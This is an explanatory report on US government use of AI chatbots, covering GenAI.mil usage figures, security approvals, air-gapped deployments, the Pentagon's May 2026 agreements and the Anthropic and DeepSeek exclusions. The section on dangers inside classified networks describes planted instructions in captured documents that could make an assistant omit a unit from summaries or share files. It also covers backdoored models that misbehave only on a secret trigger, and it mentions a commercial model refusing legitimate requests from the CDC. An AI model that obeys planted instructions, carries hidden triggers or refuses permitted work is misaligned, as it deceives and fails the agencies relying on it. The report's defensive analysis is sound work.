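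Accounts of when Grok became available conflict. The department signed an agreement with its maker, xAI, in December 2025 (Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*). Air University reported that Hegseth said in January that Grok would go live "later this month". The next month, Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) described Grok as already on the site. But the Department of War did not announce the launch of Grok for Government until 31 August, the same day as ChatGPT Mil, and Nextgov reported that day that Grok had not been formally deployed before then. Reporters in February probably mistook the agreement for the launch. By August the product carried the name of Starshield AI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Anthropic's Claude, which the department had also planned to add, was absent because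 of a dispute over military uses.

Both new chatbots have approval to handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) at Impact Level 5 (IL5). ChatGPT Mil offers chat, file uploads, projects and custom versions for repeated tasks. The Department of War intends it for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. An OpenAI official suggested that logistics staff could use it to reconcile supply and maintenance updates or draft transport requirements. A department official preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working on text, and wanted staff to be able to choose.

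The limits on use are less clear than the limits on data. Officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat. OpenAI has a separate agreement with the Pentagon that limits domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and some high-stakes decisions, but the launch announcement did not say whether those limits apply to ChatGPT Mil. When NOTUS asked about targeting, intelligence analysis and weapons work, a Pentagon official replied that the tools were certified at IL5 (*Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*). That certification determines which documents an officer may upload, but not whether the officer may use the chatbot to help plan a strike with them.

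### How many people use it?

Most of the published figures count everyone who has used GenAI.mil since it opened. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than 1 million unique users after two months. The total reached 1.2 million in April, an official told DefenseScoop (*Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, 2026). The Chief Digital and AI Office put it at over 1.6 million in June, and the Grok announcement in August gave over 1.7 million. This total can't fall, and it counts someone who tried the chatbot once in December the same as someone who uses it daily.

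Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave a much larger figure on 12 June, saying that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026)). He was almost certainly quoting the running total of users. Three weeks earlier, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported the department's count of just over 57 million prompts. That averages about 350,000 prompts a day over the 164 days since launch, so there were at most about 350,000 active users on an average day, even if each sent only one prompt. A June day was probably busier than average, but it is hard to believe it was more than four times as busy.

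Michael's starting figure of 80,000 AI users in December is also doubtful, because 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT alone. He may have compared a narrower count from before the launch with a wider one from after it.

In September, Graham reported more than 2 million users in one week, which is higher than the total since launch that the department had announced less than four weeks before. If both numbers are right and count the same thing, at least 300,000 people used GenAI.mil for the first time in those weeks. The arrival of ChatGPT or a change in how the department counts users could explain the difference between the figures.

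### Reports to Congress and other uses

Staff have used GenAI.mil mainly for administrative tasks, including emails, award nominations, job descriptions and memos. They have also built custom agents, which are versions of a model with instructions and files for one task. An official said in April that staff had created 100,000 of them in two weeks. That is too many to review individually, so the department has to rely on limits that apply to every agent and on monitoring afterwards.

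Michael's favourite example is a yearly report to Congress that takes staff 200 hours to write without AI and five with it. Congress required about 1,400 defence reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to GAO figures in Fortune (2026). If AI saved 195 hours on each, the department would gain 273,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of 150 people. But Michael did not name a particular report or say whether the five hours included checking it.

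Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, told a similar story about a team that had lost staff. The team used GenAI.mil to produce a report for Congress in about a week and told him it was their best in five years. That was the team's own assessment, and Glassman didn't name the report, so outsiders can't compare it with earlier ones. He also said there wouldn't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the efficiency gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained by replacing typewriters with computers.

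That is a fair point about the department as a whole, but a weak excuse for not measuring single tasks. The Pentagon could give reviewers reports written with and without AI, hide which is which, and have them count the factual errors. No such study of GenAI.mil appears to be public. The department has published numbers of users, prompts and agents, and claimed 100% uptime for the first two months, but none of these figures measures whether the answers were right. About 50,000 people, roughly one in thirty of the users Michael claimed, had signed up for training by June, when he also mentioned a waiting list.

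### What an IL5 approval leaves open

IL5 is a standard for protecting data, so a chatbot can meet it and still give a supply officer the wrong delivery date. Approval also doesn't mean that users will mark documents correctly and keep Secret text off the platform. Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force general who directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine that users can't simply wipe the system clean after such a mistake.

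The standard allows only US persons to administer these clouds, but a 2025 case showed that engineers abroad could still direct the work. On 15 July, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems, including systems that held IL4 and IL5 data. The engineers had no direct access, so they gave instructions to an American "digital escort", who entered the commands.

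The escorts were citizens with security clearances, but many lacked the skill to judge what they were typing. One told ProPublica that they trusted the engineers' work was harmless but couldn't really tell. A malicious engineer could have disguised a harmful command as a repair, and the escort would have carried it out. Microsoft said that its staff and contractors followed US government requirements and that its foreign workers had no direct access to customer data.

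The approval process had apparently not revealed this arrangement to the people responsible for it. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had given the Pentagon. The plan mentioned escorted access but omitted the most important fact, that the engineers were in China. An assessor who read it could have confirmed that Microsoft had a procedure for escorts without learning where the engineers were. When ProPublica's reporters first asked DISA about the programme, a spokesman could not find anyone who knew of it.

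Microsoft stopped using China-based teams for this work within days. Hegseth ordered a review of the department's cloud services. In August he announced a formal letter of concern to Microsoft, an outside audit of the escort programme, and a separate investigation of whether the engineers had harmed any systems. The Pentagon then barred cloud companies from using staff in China on its systems, and Congress added a ban to the annual defence law in December. There is no public evidence that any of the engineers stole data or planted code.

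The case involved cloud maintenance, but an approved chatbot runs on the same kind of cloud and needs the same kind of repairs. Banning workers in one country doesn't solve the whole problem, because an American engineer can also be dishonest, and an escort who cannot read code is no better at catching one. An agency can reduce the risk by giving engineers access only for a particular repair, recording every command, and having someone who understands the commands review them.

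### Civilian agencies and the budget office's rules

Civilian agencies follow similar steps under rules from the Office of Management and Budget. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 sets extra duties for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its likely effects, keep monitoring it, train its operators, and give people affected a way to appeal. A companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, requires contracts to bar companies from training their commercial models on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. A third, M-26-04 from December 2025, requires agencies to ask sellers of language models for documents on how the model works and for a way for users to report bad answers. It also requires the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral.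 The first two memorandums do not cover national security systems.

These rules don't fit a general chatbot well because the same product can have trivial and serious uses. The State Department's StateChat, for example, helps staff draft and translate. In June 2025 Reuters reported that the department planned to use it to pick members of the panels that evaluate diplomats for promotion. Using a chatbot for a task like that doesn't change its hosting or encryption, so a security approval doesn't indicate that the results need more careful checking.

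In health care, a chatbot that keeps a medical note secure could still harm a patient by leaving out an allergy. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) found a potential risk to patient safety in the department's use of AI chat tools for clinical care and documentation (*Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). That finding does not establish that any patient was injured. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, a national review required by Congress, followed in June 2026 and made three recommendations.

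The Department of Homeland Security let trained employees use approved commercial chatbots from 2023, introduced its own DHSChat to about 19,000 headquarters staff in December 2024, and withdrew permission for the commercial tools the following May. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, also built CISAChat, which searches and summarises the agency's own documents and threat reports. CISA's chief information officer told GovCIO Media & Research that CISAChat had passed privacy and security reviews.

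Smaller agencies can't easily build their own version. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, opened USAi, a single platform where agencies can try and compare models from several companies at no charge before they buy. Each agency still has to decide which data its staff may enter.

FedRAMP has tried to shorten the wait for commercial products. Under its older route, a cloud company usually needed an agency to sponsor it and had to describe hundreds of security controls in writing. The newer route, called 20x, lets a company apply without a sponsor and relies more on automated evidence that the controls are working, such as a check that every administrator's account requires a second log-in factor. FedRAMP gave priority to chatbots that agencies wanted for routine work. The faster route saves time on checking the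 cloud service, but agencies should still run their own tests.

### Britain's Copilot trials

Britain has published more about what an approved chatbot does for its users. From September to December 2024, the Government Digital Service ran a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot with more than 20,000 civil servants. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, but people who enjoy a new tool may overestimate how much time it saves.

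The Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at its own trial of 1,000 Copilot licences in the same months, using surveys, interviews and observed tasks. Copilot users wrote summaries and emails faster and better, but their data analysis in Excel was slower and worse. About a fifth of those surveyed had noticed invented information in Copilot's answers. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. The trial was small, and today's models are much stronger, so the results are a poor guide to GenAI.mil's present performance. But a trial on that scale cost far less than giving a chatbot to 3 million people, and the department learned from it which tasks to keep away from Copilot.

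## Running models on classified and air-gapped networks

Staff are not allowed to use the chatbots on GenAI.mil for text marked Secret, so intelligence analysts and military planners need a model on a network cut off from the public internet. A commercial model can run on such a network because it is a set of files containing its parameters, also called weights, and the software that uses them to answer questions. Once these files are on suitable computers, the model can run without a connection to the company that made it.

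### How the files get in

Google publishes instructions for the air-gapped version of its cloud, which an agency can install in its own building. Customers can't download the software straight onto an isolated network, as Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains, so they download it elsewhere and bring it in on an external hard drive or memory stick. Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* gives the procedure for a smaller, appliance-sized version:

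1. An operator downloads the update to a laptop with an internet connection.
2. The laptop checks the update's digital signature against Google's public key.
3. The operator copies the update to a USB drive and carries it to a machine inside the isolated environment.
4. That machine checks the signature again and unpacks the files, and the operator confirms the version number.
5. An administrator with special permissions starts the installation, which tests the machine and then replaces its software and firmware in sequence.

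This procedure updates Google's whole system, but staff can carry in a new model's weights in much the same way. The copying itself is quick, since a drive that writes one gigabyte (GB) a second takes about 17 minutes to store a 1,000 GB model.

The signature matters more than the checksum, a simpler check that Google also mentions. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file that changes if the file changes. It reveals copying errors, but an attacker who can replace the file may be able to replace the published checksum too. Only the holder of Google's private key can produce a valid signature. A valid signature proves only that the file is the one Google released, and that file could have been faulty or malicious before it was signed.

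Classified sites normally add their own controls. Security staff scan the drive for malicious code and record who brought it. They usually keep it inside afterwards, because a drive connected to a Secret system may hold Secret data. Some sites use a data diode, a device that physically limits data to one direction. The technical team then loads the weights into the memory of the local processors and switches off functions that need an internet connection, such as web search, licence checks and usage reports to the maker.

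### Air-gapped systems and classified clouds

Press reports use "air-gapped" for two arrangements. In the first, an agency keeps the computers in its own building, with no connection to any company. In the second, a cloud company builds data centres for classified work, cuts them off from the internet and connects them to the government's classified networks. The company's own security-cleared staff run these computers, much as their colleagues run an ordinary cloud.

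A cloud can be cut off from the internet and still depend on its vendor. Microsoft's Top Secret cloud is the best-known example. DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) described it as "isolated, air-gapped", but agencies that use it rely on Microsoft to run it. In 2025 TechTarget noted that Microsoft's service for OpenAI models could not be installed on customers' own premises. Google's air-gapped cloud does not need a connection to Google, and customers can host and manage it themselves.

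The simplest way to tell the two apart is to ask who employs the administrators. If the cloud company employs them, it can stop the service, and a dishonest employee might read the stored text, even though the model's maker can do neither.

A classified cloud lets several agencies share processors, so a busy agency can use capacity that others don't need at the time. The provider also installs the updates, so agencies don't have to. The market for such clouds is growing. In June 2026, AWS opened one for companies that do classified work (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*).

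### How much memory a model needs

An agency that wants its own system has to buy enough hardware for its busiest hour. When Google is the supplier, it first surveys the building for space, power, cooling and network connections, and a hardware company then delivers the racks. The processors' memory is often the main limit on the number of users, because it has to hold both the model's weights and the conversations in progress.

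The weights need

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 bytes.

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 GB at 8 bits per parameter and 500 GB at 4 bits. Storing the parameters less precisely can make the answers worse, so the agency should test the compressed copy it will run.

Each conversation needs memory as well. For every token, the model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text each time it adds a word. In a standard design, one conversation needs

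2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens.

Layers are the successive stages in which the model processes text. Key-value heads are the parallel sets of keys and values stored at each layer, and head size is how many numbers each set holds per token.

A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, 60 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 245,760 bytes of memory for each token. A conversation of 32,000 tokens (about 24,000 words), including any documents the software has retrieved, takes up 7.9 GB. A hundred such conversations at once need 786 GB.

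Google Cloud offers Gemini on NVIDIA's DGX B200 and HGX B200 servers. A DGX B200 has eight processors with a total of 1,440 GB of memory. If an agency reserves a tenth of that as working space, 1,296 GB remains.

| Precision of the weights | Memory for weights | Memory for weights and 100 conversations | Servers needed for 100 conversations | Conversations that fit on one server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
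| 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 1,786 GB | 2, sharing one copy of the weights | 37 |
| 4 bits | 500 GB | 1,286 GB | 1 | 101 |

Halving the precision of a model's weights nearly triples the number of conversations one server can handle at once, because the smaller weights leave much more memory free. Servers of this class cost several hundred thousand dollars each, and the agency must also pay for power, cooling and a guarded room.

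A server that can hold a hundred conversations at once can cover a staff of 2,000 if one in 20 is waiting for an answer or has a conversation open in memory at the busiest moment. An agency of 10,000 would need five such servers. Long documents sharply reduce the number of conversations each server can hold. TechTarget reported that Google was promising room for a million tokens in its on-premises version. In the invented model, one conversation of that length would take up 246 GB, as much as 31 ordinary ones.

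Many recent models compress their keys and values, so they need less memory than this formula gives. Enough memory doesn't guarantee fast answers, so the agency also has to time the system under a realistic load. The agency can calculate an open-weight model's memory needs before buying anything, because the publisher discloses the design. Companies seldom publish the same details for closed models, so the agency has to rely on the seller's estimate.

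### Which models have reached classified networks

The main American deployments since 2024 differ in their hosting as well as their classification level.

| Deployment | Dates | Highest level | Permitted users | Hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and later GPT-4o | Testing from May 2024; authorised January 2025 | Top Secret | US intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and authorised partners | Microsoft's Top Secret cloud |
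| Microsoft's service for OpenAI models | Authorised February 2025 | Secret | The Pentagon and its partners | Microsoft's Secret cloud |
| Claude Gov | In Pentagon use from March 2025; announced June 2025 | Top Secret | US national security staff who work in classified environments | Partner platforms, including AWS |
| Gemini on Google's air-gapped cloud | General release August 2025 | Top Secret | US intelligence and defence agencies; Google also sells it to other organisations | The customer's premises or another isolated site |
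| Agreements with eight companies | Announced May 2026 | Above Secret | The Pentagon | Differs by company |

#### Microsoft's isolated GPT-4

Microsoft switched on a GPT-4 model for US intelligence agencies on 2 May 2024. The company had worked on the system for 18 months and overhauled an AI supercomputer in Iowa for it, according to *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024). William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, said about 10,000 people could "theoretically" use it, but did not say how many had been given access.

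Chappell called it the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. That is true only if "major" means a leading closed model, since anyone could already download an open-weight model such as Llama 2 and run it on a disconnected computer. He also stressed that the model was static and could not learn from the files it read, which is true of any model while it answers. His promise was useful because it meant nobody would later train a shared model on the agencies' questions.

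Agencies could still fine-tune a copy on their own files, Chappell told DefenseScoop, and such a copy takes on the markings of those files.

The government had not yet approved the system launched in May 2024 for classified work, although headlines described it as working. DefenseScoop later explained in *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use* that the 2024 version was for testing. The government approved the newer GPT-4o for classified work on 16 January 2025. In *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025), Microsoft promised that prompts and answers would stay inside the Top Secret cloud and that OpenAI would not have access to them.

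#### Claude Gov

Anthropic built a separate set of models, Claude Gov, for American national security agencies. Its June 2025 announcement said that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product as saying that the models could work at the Top Secret level.

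Anthropic says the models refuse less often when handling classified material and are better at interpreting intelligence documents and the languages that agencies need. Refusals can be a problem for agencies whose legitimate work resembles misuse. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic and its partners then worked to fix the problem. A military analyst who asks about an enemy's explosives could be refused in the same way.

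The Pentagon began using Claude Gov through other companies' platforms in March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov's special terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon later ordered Claude's removal after a dispute over those two limits, and the resulting lawsuit made unusual detail about classified deployments public.

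#### Google's air-gapped cloud

Google Distributed Cloud was approved for classified work before Gemini became generally available on it. In 2024 the government authorised the platform for Secret and Top Secret intelligence work and for Top Secret defence work (Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*). Approval for the Pentagon's Secret work, at IL6, followed on 28 May 2025, as Palmer (2025) announced. Gemini became generally available on the air-gapped version on 27 August 2025 (SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption*, 2025).

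An approved cloud therefore does not always include an approved model, but an agency can check the published list of services that an approval covers. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, which Google last reviewed in April 2026, lists Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash at IL6. It does not give version numbers, so a buyer has to ask how old the models are. Allied governments also buy such clouds.

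### The Pentagon's agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced that several technology companies would put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the department first named seven companies and added Oracle later that day.

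The Pentagon calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", but they do different jobs, so the list doesn't mean soldiers can choose among eight chatbots. OpenAI and Google make leading models, Oracle and Amazon mainly rent out computers, and NVIDIA mainly sells processors.

The agreements cover IL6 and Impact Level 7 (IL7), a semi-official term for networks above Secret that doesn't appear in DISA's scale.

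Breaking Defense reported that the companies' AI was "now approved" for both levels, but a Pentagon spokesperson told it that some companies were on contract while others were still finalising the details. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a system cannot receive an authority to operate before anyone has decided what it consists of, so it is safer to read the announcement as permission to proceed. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) added that it was unclear how the department would use the tools.

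By September, people using Maven, the Palantir system that helps the military analyse intelligence and select targets, had switched to ChatGPT and Grok, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude, with the rest due to move by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

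Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He was defending a change he had pushed for, and he gave no test results. His argument for using several suppliers is stronger. He said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, whichever company made it, because a supplier can fall behind. An agency with several models can also switch when one fails, but each model needs its own tests, updates and memory.

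### What isolation prevents

An isolated copy of a model removes most of the ways a provider could expose a prompt. If the fuel memo never reaches OpenAI, OpenAI cannot log it, show it to a reviewer, train on it or hand it to a court. An attacker on the internet cannot reach the server either, and a link planted as in the EchoLeak attack cannot connect to the attacker's server.

The maker also can no longer switch the model off. In the spring of 2026 the Pentagon argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no view of its deployed models and no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported on 22 April.

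The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed that Anthropic only supplies the model, cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed copy. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but the Pentagon, which could examine its own systems, did not rebut the evidence. Michael had warned on 17 March that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but his next declaration, a week later, dropped the point and discussed only the risk from new versions.

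The finding applies to the model's developer. The company that runs the computers in a classified cloud can still shut them down, and the court's order does not contradict this.

Isolation also weakens any control the maker had over how the model is used. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were terms in a contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them on classified systems. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the scoring software can't intervene. The provider's abuse monitoring, which caused the 2026 dispute over zero retention, is absent on isolated networks, so only the agency can find out if an officer uses the model to look up a former spouse.

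### What can still go wrong inside

An air gap does not protect against leaks by people who have a login. Jack Teixeira, an airman who maintained computers at a base in Massachusetts, had access to a Top Secret network and shared material from it on the chat service Discord until his arrest in April 2023. He typed out some documents and photographed printouts of others. A chatbot could make this kind of theft quicker, because a dishonest employee could ask for a summary of a subject instead of opening hundreds of files.

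If folders inside the network are shared too widely, an assistant could also breach need-to-know by, for example, showing an officer who plans fuel deliveries in Europe a file about a submarine in the Pacific. This may do more harm than on an ordinary office network, because the files are more sensitive and staff may trust the network's outer defences too much.

Hostile documents are, if anything, more common on intelligence networks, because analysts collect an enemy's emails, captured files and websites and then ask a model to summarise them. The enemy could have planted instructions in this text, for example to leave a certain unit out of every summary. If the assistant can also send messages or edit files, planted instructions could make it share a document with colleagues who shouldn't see it. An agency can limit the damage by preventing a model that reads captured material from sending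 or changing anything.

A model on an isolated network still makes ordinary errors. It has no information about events after its training unless staff supply newer documents, and it cannot check facts on the web. Someone has to keep its collection of manuals current, and the model may invent an answer if it finds none there.

#### A model that arrives already sabotaged

The remaining weak point is the transfer of new files onto the network. In 2008 someone connected an infected flash drive to a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and malicious code spread to classified American networks. The same could happen with a drive that carries a model. Files in some older formats for model weights can also contain hidden code that runs when software opens them, so the receiving team should insist on a format that holds only numbers.

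A poisoned model is harder to detect than a remote switch. After the Pentagon abandoned its claim about a remote switch, it argued that Anthropic might deliver a new version with hidden malicious behaviour. The court found no articulable basis for suspecting this of Anthropic, and noted that many defence suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. The concern is reasonable for any supplier, including one with a dishonest employee or a hacked training system.

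Testing reduces this risk but does not remove it. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new version of Claude before approving it. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those from earlier models and people. These tests should catch a model that is generally biased or incompetent.

Tests are much weaker against a model that misbehaves only on a secret cue. If the cue is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible sequences. A million tests, each trying a different one at random, would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Signatures don't help either if someone sabotaged the model before its maker signed the file. It is more reliable to limit what any model can do, for example by requiring a person to approve every order it drafts.

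### Slow updates and scarce engineers

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. On an air-gapped network, someone at every site has to fetch the fix, check it, carry it in and install it. During that delay, attackers on the internet can't exploit the flaw directly, but an insider or someone who plants a document on the network can.

Updating the model itself is a larger job. According to the district court, nobody can patch a Claude model the way they patch ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model, which replaces the old one completely and goes through the tests again. An agency that has written instructions and built tools around the old model also has to check that they still work with the new one.

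People who repair models on classified networks need security clearances. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance, which lets the company support classified projects, took 18 months of vetting. Error logs may contain classified text, so an on-site engineer may be unable to send them to the maker's ordinary support team and would then have to reproduce the fault elsewhere with harmless data. Google warns that its usual software interface for support requests may not be available on its isolated cloud.

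Staff notice missing functions as well as old models. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, and it came from a complaint about GenAI.mil, which is unclassified. The official complained in particular that GenAI.mil had no programming interface and could not work inside an email inbox. But a classified network has the same obstacles and more, because each connection to a mailbox or database needs its own security review.

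Publicly known dates give a rough measure of the delay before OpenAI's models reach classified networks. The public could use GPT-4 in March 2023, and Microsoft's isolated version opened for testing about 14 months later. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and intelligence agencies could use it for Top Secret work eight months later. By then OpenAI had released o1, a model with stronger reasoning.

Part of the delay comes from separate approvals. The Pentagon approved Microsoft's OpenAI service for controlled unclassified information in September 2024 and for Secret data in early February 2025 (Phillips, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*). A higher classification doesn't always mean a longer wait. The Top Secret approval came in January 2025, before the Secret one, because the intelligence agencies have their own process.

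These delays predate the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models. The May agreements might have shortened them, but the announcement doesn't show whether they did, because it names companies and not model versions.

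## Barring a supplier: the DeepSeek and Anthropic cases

The Pentagon's classified-network agreements of May 2026 did not include Anthropic, although the department had used the company's Claude Gov models since March 2025. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic by law in March 2026. Any agency can let a contract lapse and buy something else, but an exclusion order bars agencies from buying a named supplier's products or makes them remove those in use, and it can also bind their contractors. In 2026 the US government used this power against DeepSeek, whose servers are in China, and against Anthropic, an American company that had refused a contract term.

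### The exclusion laws

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives the government two ways to exclude a supplier. In the first, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body, reviews a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. The Department of Homeland Security can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). The first order barred Acronis AG, a Swiss software company, from intelligence contracts. It took effect on 11 July 2025, but the director's office did not publish it until 18 September (Morgan Lewis, *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order*, 2025).

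The Act's other route, section 4713, lets the head of one agency act without the council. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026) sets out the steps. The agency head must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing a supply chain risk, and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to reply first, but in an urgent case the agency head may act and give notice afterwards. The supplier then has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington and the only court that may hear the challenge.

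The Pentagon also has an older statute of its own, section 3252. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Congress passed it because global supply chains had left military networks open to attack. The statute covers only national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command and weapons. The defence secretary must consult procurement officials, make the same two written findings, and tell congressional committees which milder measures the department considered.

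Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, according to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. Contractors may not use that AI in their work on defence contracts. The defence secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, security testing, military operations or mission-critical functions. The secretary also had to consider a similar ban on other AI companies that are based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, are controlled by those states, or appear on certain US government lists.

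| Legal tool | Who decides | What they must find | Notice to the supplier | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 Act, council route | Homeland Security, the Pentagon or the Director of National Intelligence, each for its own agencies | A national security risk, after the council's recommendation | 30 days to answer the recommendation | The agencies under the order, and their contractors |
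| 2018 Act, section 4713 | The head of one agency | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate the product, and nothing milder will do | Before the decision, or afterwards in an urgent case | That agency, and contractors in their work for it |
| Section 3252 | The defence secretary | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, and nothing milder will do | None under the statute, though the Constitution may require it | Suppliers to the Pentagon's national security systems |
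| Section 1532 | Congress for DeepSeek; the defence secretary for other companies | Nothing further for DeepSeek; a risk to national security for the others | None | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it |

The laws differ most in how much of a contractor's business they cover. Suppose a company sells the supply officer's unit a fuel-delivery tracking program with Claude built in. Routine logistics software is not normally a national security system, so section 3252 would not apply. Section 4713 could, because it covers information technology more broadly and lets an agency bar subcontractors as well as direct suppliers.

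### DeepSeek: from device bans to a civilian order

The first American bans on DeepSeek were instructions to staff. In late January 2025, as the company's chatbot climbed the app store charts, the US Navy told its members not to use it for work or personal tasks. At the end of that month, Taiwan barred its public agencies from using DeepSeek, and in early February Australia ordered federal agencies to remove the company's products from government devices.

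American states followed. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes action by the governors of Texas, New York and Virginia. Virginia's order barred state employees from using DeepSeek's AI on state-issued devices and contractors from using it on the state's equipment. It also barred everyone, which would include visitors with private phones, from using it over the state's wireless networks. Bills in Georgia and Kansas would have covered other Chinese models too.

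Civilian federal agencies had no common rule until the Department of Homeland Security issued Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01 under the 2018 Act. The order is dated 24 July 2026 but first became public on 19 October, the day before the Federal Register printed it. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the notice, reports that agencies must immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and must remove their products from government systems. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

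Agencies could request exceptions within a 60-day window. If that window opened on the date of the order, it closed on 22 September, four weeks before the makers of products built on DeepSeek could read the order and ask a customer agency to apply for one. The department signed the order almost three months before announcing it, which also matters for judging its motive. Chen (2026), in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, noted that the ban came a couple of days after DeepSeek released its latest model, but that is true only of the announcement.

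The order does not cover the Pentagon, which already had section 1532, or national security systems and systems for the most tightly held intelligence.

The notice alleges that DeepSeek's models "present multiple threat vectors", according to Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*. The stated concerns include the location of DeepSeek's servers in China and the possibility that Chinese authorities could access the company's systems and obtain sensitive American data. Despite the headline, DeepSeek had not responded, and the reply Chan reports came from the Chinese government. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that China opposes "overstretching" the concept of national security and would protect its companies' rights, but she did not address where the data goes.

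### Do the reasons cover a downloaded model?

The concern about servers is well founded for DeepSeek's own chatbot, because the Chinese state can compel companies to hand over data and DeepSeek has already left a database of chats exposed. It does not apply when an agency runs DeepSeek's model on its own machines.

| What the agency uses | Can its text reach DeepSeek's servers? | What else could go wrong |
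|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's website or app | Yes | Flaws or bias in the model |
| Another company's app that passes questions to DeepSeek | Yes | The same, and a second company that may store the text |
| DeepSeek's weights in an American cloud | No, if the cloud company runs them itself | Flaws or bias in the model; a leak from the cloud company |
| DeepSeek's weights on an isolated machine | No | Flaws or bias in the model |
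| A different model trained on DeepSeek's answers | No | Flaws or bias copied from DeepSeek |

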